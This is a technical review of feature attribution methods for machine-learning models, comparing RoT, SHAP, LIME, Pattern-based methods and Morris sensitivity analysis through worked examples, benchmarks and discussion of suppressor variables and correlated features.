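$J$ is the set of known features, and $G$ is the estimate when none are known. The contribution $f_j(x_j)$ depends only on the value of feature $j$. $F$ leaves the sum unchanged for numerical outputs and is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, for yes-or-no outputs. The contributions are also the attributions, so the feature with the largest $|f_j(x_j)|$ is the most important for the input $x$.

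The same contributions have to serve for every possible set $J$. RoT chooses them to minimize

$$\sum_{J\subseteq N}\sum_{x\in X}p^{|J|}(1-p)^{n-|J|}\;\ell\Bigl[C(x),\;F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $X$ is the set of recorded inputs, $p$ is the probability that any one feature is known, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. With three features and $p=1/2$, each of the eight subsets has a weight of 1/8.

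In the simplest version, each contribution is a straight line, $a_j(x_j+b_j)$. Another version adds several bell-shaped curves to the line, so a medium income can score higher than both a low and a high one. For text, the features are tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model converts each token to a list of numbers, and all tokens share the same weights.

### Why dropout minimizes it without new queries

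With 20 features, the objective contains more than a million terms for each recorded case. But $p^{|J|}(1-p)^{n-|J|}$ is the probability that exactly the features in $J$ remain if we keep each feature with probability $p$, independently of the others. The objective is therefore an average over random choices of which features to hide, so we can minimize it by sampling. For each case, the training program hides some features at random, compares the sum of the remaining features' contributions with the recorded output, and adjusts the contributions slightly. Over many cases, these adjustments average out to the ones the full objective would give.

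This procedure is called dropout. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) randomly removed units of a neural network during training to prevent overfitting. Rawal and colleagues apply dropout to the contributions instead, and fitting takes only slightly longer than fitting the same sum with nothing hidden.

To hide an applicant's income, RoT drops one term from its own sum and compares the rest with the decision the bank's model made on the complete application. The bank's model never receives an altered application. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra queries to explain one prediction of a language model, and LIME needs 5,000.

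The time saved grows with the number of predictions to explain. For a language model that predicts the outcomes of court appeals, the first RoT explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. However, RoT can't explain an isolated prediction, because it needs other recorded cases (401 in the court test) to fit the contributions.

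In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues had already trained a second model to predict a model's output from partly hidden inputs. They computed Shapley values from its predictions, which gives conditional SHAP. RoT's second model is a plain sum, so its terms can serve as scores without any Shapley calculation. Rawal and colleagues call RoT the first local, model-agnostic method to define importance by how well features predict the output, but this overlooks conditional SHAP, whose scores also depend on what each feature reveals about the output.

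### The model f = x₁ again

For the model $f=x_1$, we can work out RoT's scores by hand. As before, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Let $p=1/2$, let $\ell$ be the squared error, and let the contributions be $a_1x_1$ and $a_2x_2$. The average output is 0, so $G=0$. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be 1 when the feature is known and 0 when it is hidden. Each of them averages 1/2 and their product averages 1/4, so the objective is

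$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-m_1a_1x_1-m_2a_2x_2)^2\bigr]=1-(a_1+0.8\,a_2)+\tfrac12\bigl(a_1^2+a_2^2\bigr)+0.4\,a_1a_2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $a_1$ and $a_2$ to zero gives

$$a_1+0.4\,a_2=1,\qquad a_2+0.4\,a_1=0.8.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.84\,a_1=0.68$, so $a_1\approx0.81$ and $a_2\approx0.48$. These are also the scores at the input (1, 1). RoT therefore gives substantial credit to a feature that the model does not use, whereas interventional SHAP gives it none.

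The table shows why these weights beat the model's own formula on RoT's objective. Each row is equally likely.

| Known features | Squared error with weights 1 and 0 | Squared error with weights 0.81 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x_1$ | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| $x_2$ | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| both | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Giving weight to $x_2$ causes small errors when $x_1$ is known but prevents a large error when only $x_2$ is known. As a result, the scores don't add up to the output. At (1, 1) they total 1.29, although the model returns 1.

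More data would not remove the credit for $x_2$. An ordinary regression on the same records, with nothing hidden, finds the weights 1 and 0 exactly. The credit comes from the hiding, which has the same effect as a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-m_1a_1x_1-m_2a_2x_2)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)\bigr)^2\Bigr]+\tfrac14\bigl(a_1^2+a_2^2\bigr).$$

Because the weights are squared, two moderate weights are penalized less than one large one. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) derives a similar but approximate penalty for logistic regression, to which cases with confident predictions contribute less.

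The amount of credit also depends on $p$. For a correlation $\rho$, the same steps give

$$a_1=\frac{1-p\rho^2}{1-p^2\rho^2},\qquad a_2=\frac{\rho(1-p)}{1-p^2\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, the weight of $x_2$ is 0.72 if the fraction $p$ of known features is 0.1, and 0.17 if it is 0.9. As $p$ approaches 1, the weight of $x_2$ approaches 0 and the weight of the other feature approaches 1. If the two features are identical, each gets a weight of $1/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 for $p=1/2$.

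At (1, 1) RoT still ranks the right feature, $x_1$, first, but when $x_1$ is close to its average of 0, its contribution is small and $x_2$ can outrank it. With $p=1/2$, this happens for 16 per cent of inputs at a correlation of 0.5, for 26 per cent at 0.8 and for 36 per cent at 0.95. Conditional SHAP also ranks $x_2$ first for 30 per cent of inputs at a correlation of 0.8.

### The sensitive-feature test

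Rawal and colleagues tested whether RoT identifies the feature behind a decision by repeating the ten-model test they had used for AXE. Each model bases its decisions on one sensitive feature, gender in the credit models and race in the criminal justice models, so a correct explanation ranks that feature first. The models' designers built them to mislead SHAP or LIME into ranking an unimportant decoy feature first instead.

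The table gives the percentage of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first or among the top three. Each row is one model, and the second column lists the explainer that the model was meant to mislead. COMPAS is the dataset on reoffending.

| Data (number of decoys) | Explainer | Explainer, first | Explainer, top three | RoT, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (1) | LIME | 0.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 |
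| German credit (1) | SHAP | 0.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS (1) | LIME | 0.0 | 41.9 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS (1) | SHAP | 1.9 | 76.8 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS (2) | LIME | 0.3 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS (2) | SHAP | 35.0 | 71.2 | 100.0 |
| Communities and Crime (1) | LIME | 0.0 | 0.5 | 89.5 |
| Communities and Crime (1) | SHAP | 4.0 | 54.0 | 90.5 |
| Communities and Crime (2) | LIME | 0.0 | 1.5 | 91.0 |
| Communities and Crime (2) | SHAP | 1.0 | 38.0 | 90.0 |

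RoT ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89 per cent of explanations for every model, and in all explanations for six models. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5 per cent, except on COMPAS with two decoys, where SHAP did so in 35 per cent. In that case, SHAP ranked one of the decoys first more often, in 41 per cent of explanations.

SHAP did less badly than its first-place figures suggest. The sensitive feature was among its top three in 38 to 77 per cent of explanations. With LIME, it was in the top three in at most 42 per cent, and in 2 per cent or fewer for three of the five models.

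All of RoT's mistakes were on the Communities and Crime data, and it never ranked a decoy first. The example of $f=x_1$ suggests an explanation. The cases in this dataset are communities, so race is probably a share of the population. When that share is close to average, its contribution is small, and a correlated feature can rank first. In the other two datasets, the cases are individuals, and gender and race are categories with no middle values.

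The AXE results fit this explanation. On Communities and Crime, explanations that named a feature that was neither sensitive nor a decoy predicted the model's decision in 78 to 79 per cent of cases, slightly more often than explanations that named a decoy. On the other two datasets, they predicted it less often than explanations that named a decoy. So Communities and Crime is the dataset where other features are most likely to carry information about the sensitive one.

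This is strong evidence that RoT can find a dominant feature where SHAP and LIME fail, but the test suits RoT very well. One feature determines the decision, so a plain sum can represent the model almost perfectly. A logistic regression on the recorded decisions would probably pass too. None of the models was designed to mislead RoT, so the result doesn't show how RoT would perform against one that was.

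A comparison with conditional SHAP would also have been informative, because it too depends only on the model's behaviour on realistic data. In an experiment by Frye and colleagues, two models of personal income made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of people. Interventional SHAP gave sex a global score of zero for one of the models, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both. Conditional SHAP might therefore have done well on the ten models. The test shows that it helps to use only real inputs, but it can't show whether RoT's way of using them is better.

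### Agreement with human annotators

Rawal and colleagues also compared explanations of the court model with the passages that law students had marked as responsible for each decision. The measure was roughly the probability that a marked passage scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives about 0.5. Over 101 cases, RoT averaged 0.77, SHAP 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62.

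This is weaker evidence than the sensitive-feature test, because the students explained the court's decision and didn't know what the model used. Rawal and colleagues dropped the cases that the model got wrong, but a model can reach the right verdict from the wrong passage, as with the time stamp on the X-rays. They acknowledge in a footnote that agreement with the students may not mean a better explanation. They had also objected, when proposing AXE, to scoring image explanations by whether they highlight the "correct" region, regardless of what the model used.

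RoT's lead over SHAP is also small, and it shrinks to 0.77 against 0.76 when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. In a similar test on film reviews that GPT-4.1 nano had classified, RoT scored 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random scores. Rawal and colleagues didn't run SHAP or LIME in that test because of the number of queries they need.

They also chose not to report RoT's scores on OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares explanations with fixed linear weights, the kind of reference they had objected to when proposing AXE. But AXE would not be a neutral replacement, because it rewards nearly the same thing that RoT optimizes. The ten models provide the main evidence from features whose role was known beforehand, apart from a test on diabetes data in which RoT gave almost no credit to an uninformative age feature.

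### Correlated stand-ins

RoT can score features that the system never received. Rawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano to pick out IT workers from résumé summaries. They then added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the data for RoT, although the model had seen only the summaries. RoT gave all three attributes negligible scores, in line with an earlier study. Large scores would have shown that the decisions were related to these attributes, but not that the model had used them.

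For an audit of Amazon's product rankings, for example, journalists at The Markup collected pairs of products from Amazon's search results and trained a model to predict which one Amazon listed first. When applied directly to the rankings, RoT usually ranked "brand is Amazon" as the most important feature and often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues present the high rank of "sold by Amazon" as a new sign that Amazon may favour products it sells itself.

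But Amazon probably sells most products of its own brands, so RoT would credit the seller even if only the brand affected the ranking. One of the models that Rawal and colleagues trained to imitate Amazon used only the brand and predicted 72 per cent of pairs correctly. Four others, which used more features, predicted between 69 and 71 per cent correctly. The seller therefore seems to add little once the brand is known. But the seller had the second-largest weight in two of those four models, so the audit doesn't establish whether it has an effect of its own.

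An auditor sometimes wants an attribution method to credit a feature that the model doesn't read but that is correlated with features it does. Frye and colleagues point out that if the other features reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without reading sex. They describe conditional SHAP as measuring a model's dependence on "the information content of each feature", and the same description largely fits RoT. Such a measure suits an auditor who wants to know whether decisions differ between men and women, but an engineer who has to find which input to remove needs to know which features the model reads.

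*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known features directly, as interventional SHAP does, but averages only over realistic combinations of feature values.

The result depends on how wide that region is. For $f=x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, suppose a combination counts as realistic when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at most 2, which covers 99.8 per cent of the data. Knowing that $x_2=1$ then raises the expected output only to 0.28, and the score of $x_2$ at (1, 1) is 0.14. If the limit is 1, which covers 89 per cent of the data, the score rises to 0.36, close to the 0.40 of conditional SHAP. ManifoldShap also has to query the model, so it can't replace RoT when an auditor has only records.

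### Interactions that a sum can't express

In RoT, a feature's contribution depends only on its own value, so two clerks get the same score for their job even if their other features differ. This causes errors even when the features are independent.

With independent features and squared error, a feature's best contribution is the amount by which knowing that feature alone changes the expected output, whatever the value of $p$. Partial dependence measures this same pure effect, which leaves out interactions. In the earlier loan example, the bank denies 60 per cent of applications from clerks and 30 per cent overall, so being a clerk scores 0.30. The full scores for the 22-year-old clerk who earns 800 are as follows.

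| | Job | Income | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.07 | 0.70 |

(The SHAP scores add up to 0.70 before rounding.) Adding RoT's scores to the average of 0.30 gives a 70 per cent chance of denial, although the model is certain to deny this loan. The missing 0.30 comes from interactions, mostly between being a clerk and having a low income. RoT also gives a score of 0.30 to the job of a clerk who earns 5,000, even though the model grants every loan at that income, whatever the job.

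RoT fails completely on some models. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of points that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers without error, so a correct explanation of an outlier gives those five features the highest scores. Interventional SHAP did not give them the highest scores for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

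RoT would give every feature a score of about zero here. A reading of 1 is just as common among outliers as among other points, so no feature predicts the model's output by itself, and a sum of separate contributions can't represent one feature differing from the others. Conditional SHAP succeeds because it also uses the information that several features carry jointly. RoT's failure comes from its additive form rather than from defining importance by prediction. Adding terms for pairs of features would help with simple interactions, but it would require more data, and the extra terms would have to be divided between features, which is the problem Shapley values were meant to solve.

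### Inputs that nobody recorded

RoT describes how outputs vary across the recorded cases, which may differ from what happens when someone changes an input. If an applicant raised $x_2$ from 0 to 1 under the model $f=x_1$, the RoT score of $x_2$ would rise by 0.48 but the output would stay the same. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with conditional SHAP when their loan applicants changed features the model did not use.

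The records may also lack whole combinations of features. Suppose a bank's model denies loans to anyone under 25 who earns more than 200,000, and no such person has applied yet. RoT has no case that shows this rule. Interventional SHAP might detect it by combining a young applicant's age with an older applicant's income. Frye and colleagues would consider this a flaw in SHAP, because the model has never been trained on such people and its response to them may be arbitrary. But that response matters a great deal if the bank later starts serving young professional athletes.

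Even then, the bank couldn't tell from a SHAP score which combination caused the denials, so it would do better to query the model directly about such applicants. Outside auditors often can't query the model. According to Rawal and colleagues, Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act lets regulators see a system's outputs on fixed data but not obtain new outputs. RoT can work under that restriction, but it can't establish how the system treats unrecorded cases, because models that agree on every recorded input may behave differently on a new one.

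## Features that do not predict the outcome but that the model uses

Rawal and colleagues also tested whether RoT ignores a feature unrelated to the outcome. They transformed diabetes data so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on the transformed data. RoT gave age almost no weight, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. Rawal and colleagues count this against SHAP and LIME, but a model can use a feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome, and an attribution method should then give that feature some weight.

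### The diabetes test

The original data has eight features, including age, glucose level and body mass index. To remove the information about age, Rawal and colleagues used FairPCA, a method that replaced the eight features with seven combinations of them. They then trained a logistic regression and explained 154 of its predictions with standard SHAP, LIME and RoT software.

The explanations in this test are meant to provide information about diabetes, not about the model. Scientists use SHAP this way. Rawal and colleagues searched 1,151 articles on explainable AI and science and found 56 that used explanations to propose new hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP. A researcher who took SHAP's scores in this test as facts about diabetes would wrongly conclude that age matters.

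SHAP may still have been right about the model. Rawal and colleagues write in their appendix that no model trained on the transformed data can use information about age, which would make any credit for age a mistake. But interventional SHAP gives a feature a score of zero if its coefficient in a logistic regression is zero. Sampling error is unlikely to have changed this, because eight features have only 256 subsets. SHAP's scores therefore suggest that the data still had an age column and that the model gave it a nonzero coefficient. (Rawal and colleagues don't describe how they got from the seven combinations back to a score for age.)

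A regression can give an irrelevant column some weight by chance. It can also have a good reason to do so.

### A blank sample that improves a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital estimates the severity of a disease, $z$, from a blood test. The machine drifts from day to day, so the reading is $x_1=z+n$, where $n$ is the drift. The laboratory also runs a sample with no blood in it, which gives $x_2=n$. Let $z$ and $n$ be independent and standard normal.

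The blank sample, $x_2$, contains no information about the patient, but $x_1-x_2$ equals $z$ exactly. Without $x_2$, the best estimate of $z$ is $x_1/2$, with an error variance of 1/2. A feature like $x_2$, which is unrelated to the outcome but cancels noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

If a patient has a severity of 1 on a day when the drift is 2, the reading is 3, the blank sample is 2, and the model $f=x_1-x_2$ returns 1. Interventional SHAP attributes 3 to the reading and −2 to the blank sample. LIME, fitted close to the input, gives them slopes of 1 and −1.

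Conditional SHAP gives the blank sample less. The expected output is 0 when only the blank sample is known, 1.5 when only the reading is known, and 1 when both are known, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1.5-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1.5)=-0.25.$$

Rawal and colleagues don't give RoT's weights for a suppressor, so the following is a new calculation from RoT's objective. As in the calculation for $f=x_1$, each feature is known with probability 1/2, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ mark the known ones. The reading has a variance of 2, the blank sample has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The expected squared error is

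$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z-m_1a_1x_1-m_2a_2x_2)^2\bigr]=1-a_1+a_1^2+\tfrac12a_2^2+\tfrac12a_1a_2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$2a_1+\tfrac12a_2=1,\qquad a_2+\tfrac12a_1=0,$$

so $a_1=4/7\approx0.57$ and $a_2=-2/7\approx-0.29$. RoT shrinks the suppressor's weight but doesn't remove it. The blank sample helps only when the reading is also known, and when it is known alone, any weight on it makes the prediction worse. If each feature is known with probability $p$, the blank sample's weight is $-p$ times the reading's, so it vanishes only as $p$ approaches 0. RoT's result on the diabetes data therefore doesn't show that it would ignore a strong suppressor.

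The table gives each method's scores for this patient. The last column compares the typical size of the two scores (the root mean square over all patients).

| Method | Reading | Blank sample | Size of blank sample's score relative to reading's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (slopes) | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Interventional SHAP | 3 | −2 | 71% |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | −0.25 | 45% |
| RoT | 1.71 | −0.57 | 35% |
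| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Pattern, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives one set of scores for the whole dataset.

### Which methods give a suppressor no credit

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores for a more general case, where the outcome is one of two classes and the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best linear model weights the features in the ratio 1 to $-cs_1/s_2$.

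Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score when $c$ isn't zero. Pattern gives it zero, and so does FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with one feature. Wilming and colleagues say these two methods succeed because they use correlations in the training data. Using correlations can't be sufficient, since conditional SHAP uses them too.

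They also warn that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not rule out suppressors. With $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, for example, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large. This is a serious problem for methods that report slopes but less so for SHAP, because changing the suppressor's units changes its slope but not its SHAP score, and the typical size of that score is always smaller than the informative feature's.

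Deleting the suppressor also reduces the model's accuracy, so a deletion test counts it as important. In the hospital example, removing the blank sample from the formula raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. A benchmark that checks attributions by deletion therefore gives higher scores to methods that identify the features the model uses, even where the benchmark's designers wanted to know which features relate to the outcome.

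### Images with suppressor pixels

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tests attribution methods on images of 8 by 8 pixels. A class-dependent signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a random distractor appears in the upper left and upper right. A model can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left, so the upper-right pixels are suppressors. The ground truth for feature importance includes only the signal pixels.

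They trained logistic regressions on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and measured roughly the probability that a signal pixel gets a higher score than a pixel without signal. On the clearest images, which the regressions classified almost perfectly, Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled) levelled off at about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. SHAP did moderately well and Anchors did poorly. They ran SHAP in its conditional mode, so its result fits the hospital example, where conditional SHAP reduced the suppressor's score but did not remove it.

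These results are weak evidence of how well the methods describe the regressions, which did use the upper right corner, so a method that reported their weights perfectly would be penalised. The ground truth also favours Pattern. It consists of the pixels that vary with the class, and Pattern measures how pixels vary with the model's output, which nearly always matches the class. A drawback of the best-performing methods related to Pattern was that their maps for single images barely resembled the image and closely matched the average map.

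*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to neural networks and harder tasks. Each task has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, which contain T-shaped or L-shaped Tetris pieces.

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | which shape appears, each in a fixed place |
| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it |
| Rigid | which shape appears, moved and rotated at random |
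| XOR | whether the two shapes are both added, both subtracted, or one of each |

The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a model can use a pixel beside the shape to cancel noise on the shape. Clark and colleagues applied 16 methods to three types of model and measured, among other things, the fraction of the attribution that fell on the correct pixels.

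In most cases, the methods did worse on smoothed noise than on random noise, especially in the rigid task. No method was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear task but not on most of the others. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that does not use the model beat nearly every method in the rigid and XOR tasks.

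Suppressors may not account for the whole drop, because the shape in the rigid task was also fainter on smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shape in each task so that the models could reach 80 per cent accuracy. In the rigid task, they gave it a weight of 0.575 on random noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise. The XOR task is a better comparison because the weight was 0.1 on both kinds of noise. Smoothing also leaves the shape with the sharpest edges in the image, which helps explain the edge detector's success.

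The XOR task also shows why it is hard to define importance as a statistical relation to the outcome. Each shape is added as often in one class as in the other, so no single pixel predicts the class. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes' pixels as important, because the class depends on them by construction. But if a feature is important whenever it is informative in combination with others, then the blank sample is important too, because it and the reading together determine the severity.

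Telling these cases apart requires knowing what causes what. The severity affects the reading but not the blank sample. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same point in causal terms and describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. A collider is a common effect of two causes, in this case the reading. Once its value is known, each cause gives information about the other, even though the two are unrelated.

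### Correcting LIME's weights

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts Pattern to single predictions. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with the linear model that LIME or KernelSHAP fits around an input. It then scores each feature by its covariance with that linear model's output among nearby training examples. It uses this output rather than the true label because covariance with the label would describe the task, not the model.

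PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. However, Gjølbye and colleagues first tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which a user with real data wouldn't have.

PatternLocal shrinks a suppressor's score less when the neighbourhood is smaller. In the hospital example, if it weights training examples by a bell curve with standard deviation $h$, the blank sample's score is $-1/(1+h^2)$ times the reading's, which is −0.1 for $h=3$ but −0.5 for $h=1$. The method relies on the correlation between the reading and the blank sample to recognize the suppressor, and within a small neighbourhood the two are almost uncorrelated. Gjølbye and colleagues prove that a suppressor gets a score of exactly zero in their own example, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset.

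### A watermark that stands out in every model

A feature can also get a high score just because it is easy to see. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered part of the picture in 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images. In a second version, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared.

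The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Networks trained on the second version stayed at 0.89.

The attributions hardly reflected this difference. All five methods tested, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average score, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly distributed in training explained 2 to 3 per cent.

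Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values. The networks classified equally well, but the version of SHAP now scored the watermarked area lower than the same area in images without one. The baseline is a likely cause. If it is zero, a pixel's score grows with its distance from zero, so the same watermark can get a high or a low score depending on whether bright pixels have high or low values.

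Clark and colleagues' test shows that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network learned a shortcut. A watermark can still change the output of a network that never saw one in training, so the method may be right to highlight it. To check for a shortcut, an auditor needs to compare the network with one that can't have learned it, or remove the watermark and query the model again. Clark and colleagues didn't test LIME or KernelSHAP, which may behave differently.

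### Faithful to the model or to the data?

The best argument for describing the model is that its inputs can fail. If contamination raises the reading of the hospital's blank sample from 2 to 5, the estimated severity falls from 1 to −2. If the explanation gives the blank sample no credit, an engineer will look for the fault in the wrong place.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a marker whose normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level, so it uses sex even though sex alone does not predict who has the disease. An auditor checking whether the model uses sex should find that it does. Chen and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

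The same example also gives a reason not to highlight such features. A doctor who sees that sex is "important" may conclude that it affects the risk of disease, or may distrust a good model for using an irrelevant feature. Wilming and colleagues argue that people naturally take an important feature to be related to the outcome, so an explanation should highlight only features that are. They add that changing one feature alone reveals little about how a model behaves in its intended use, where the features vary together. That is reasonable for normal operation, but in the case of the contaminated sample, a fault breaks the correlation.

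A scientist who only wants to know whether a feature is related to the outcome may not need an explanation of a model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also assigned importance to body mass index, which the model didn't use, but they note that a simple correlation analysis can find such proxies too. Models are more useful to scientists when features matter in combination, as in the XOR task, where testing one feature at a time fails.

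Conditional SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", can credit features that are unrelated to the outcome, such as the blank sample, which the model uses. It also credits body mass index, which is related to the outcome, although the model doesn't use it.

| Feature | Does the model use it? | Is it related to the outcome by itself? | Correct score for debugging or audit | Correct score for finding related features |
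|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood reading | yes | yes | nonzero | nonzero |
| Blank sample | yes | no | nonzero | zero |
| Body mass index | no | yes | zero | nonzero |

For choosing a debugging or audit method, the most useful tests are those with a known model, such as Carmichael and Scheirer's formulas or the ten models built to mislead SHAP and LIME. For science and medicine, the suppressor tests and the diabetes test are more relevant. RoT's low score for age in the diabetes test counts in its favour here. Even a method that passes these tests may pick out features that are associated with the outcome but don't cause it.

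Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two aims by keeping only features that an attribution method highlights and that are also related to the outcome. If the method correctly identifies what the model uses, this would keep the blood reading and drop the blank sample and body mass index. In the XOR task, however, it would drop every pixel of both shapes.

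## Morris-style sensitivity analysis when the relevant features change from input to input

A model can use a feature for some inputs and ignore it for others. For example, a hospital's model might use one blood marker for adults and a different one for children. An overall ranking would put both markers near the top, although each patient's result depends on only one of them. Engineers use Morris's method to produce such overall rankings, but it can also explain a single prediction if the changes it makes to features start from the input for that prediction.

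### Elementary effects

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, wanted to find the important inputs of computer simulations that were too complicated to analyse mathematically. His method starts at a random point and changes one input at a time by a fixed step $\Delta$, in random order, until every input has moved. Each change gives an elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the step:

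$$d_i(x)=\frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k)-f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

A walk through $k$ inputs visits $k+1$ points and gives one elementary effect per input. With $r$ walks, the model has to run $r(k+1)$ times, so ten walks through 20 inputs take 210 runs. Three numbers summarize the $r$ effects of each input:

$$\mu_i=\frac1r\sum_{t=1}^r d_i^{(t)},\qquad \mu_i^*=\frac1r\sum_{t=1}^r\bigl|d_i^{(t)}\bigr|,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{t=1}^r\bigl(d_i^{(t)}-\mu_i\bigr)^2}.$$

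Morris used the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of each input's elementary effects. *Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (2013) explains how to interpret them together. If both are small, the input has no influence. A large mean with a small spread indicates a strong linear effect, and a large spread means the effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

*An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) introduced the mean absolute effect $\mu^*$ because positive and negative effects can cancel in the ordinary mean, making an important input seem unimportant. The paper also improved the walks by generating 500 to 1,000 candidates and keeping, for example, the ten that lie farthest apart.

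Morris's method takes much less computation than Sobol's indices, which divide up the variance of the output. *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (van Stein, Raponi and colleagues, 2022) tested several sensitivity analysis methods on models with fewer than 100 features. *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2025) reports that, in that comparison, Morris's method took the least computation and was no less accurate than the others.

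### A function that switches between two features

Suppose the output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $x_3$ otherwise, and all three features are uniform between −1 and 1. Morris's four-level grid has the values −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the usual step is 4/3. The table shows two walks that start at (−1, −1/3, −1) and differ only in the order in which the features change.

| Order of changes | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Effect of $x_3$ |
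|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the first walk, $x_2$ moves while $x_1$ is still negative, and $x_3$ moves after $x_1$ has become positive, so neither move affects the output. In the second walk, both moves affect it. The results below are averages over all possible walks.

| Feature | Mean | Mean absolute effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
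| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| $x_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $x_3$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The feature $x_1$ decides which of the other two features counts, yet its mean effect is zero. This matters in practice because *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) defines the Morris score as the signed mean effect in its benchmark of explanation methods.

The features $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie on every measure. The tie is correct for the model as a whole, and a global ranking is often all an engineer needs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), for instance, found that Morris's method and SHAP gave largely the same top three inputs for a physiology simulator, although it stresses that the two methods are used to answer different questions. But the tie does not help explain a single prediction.

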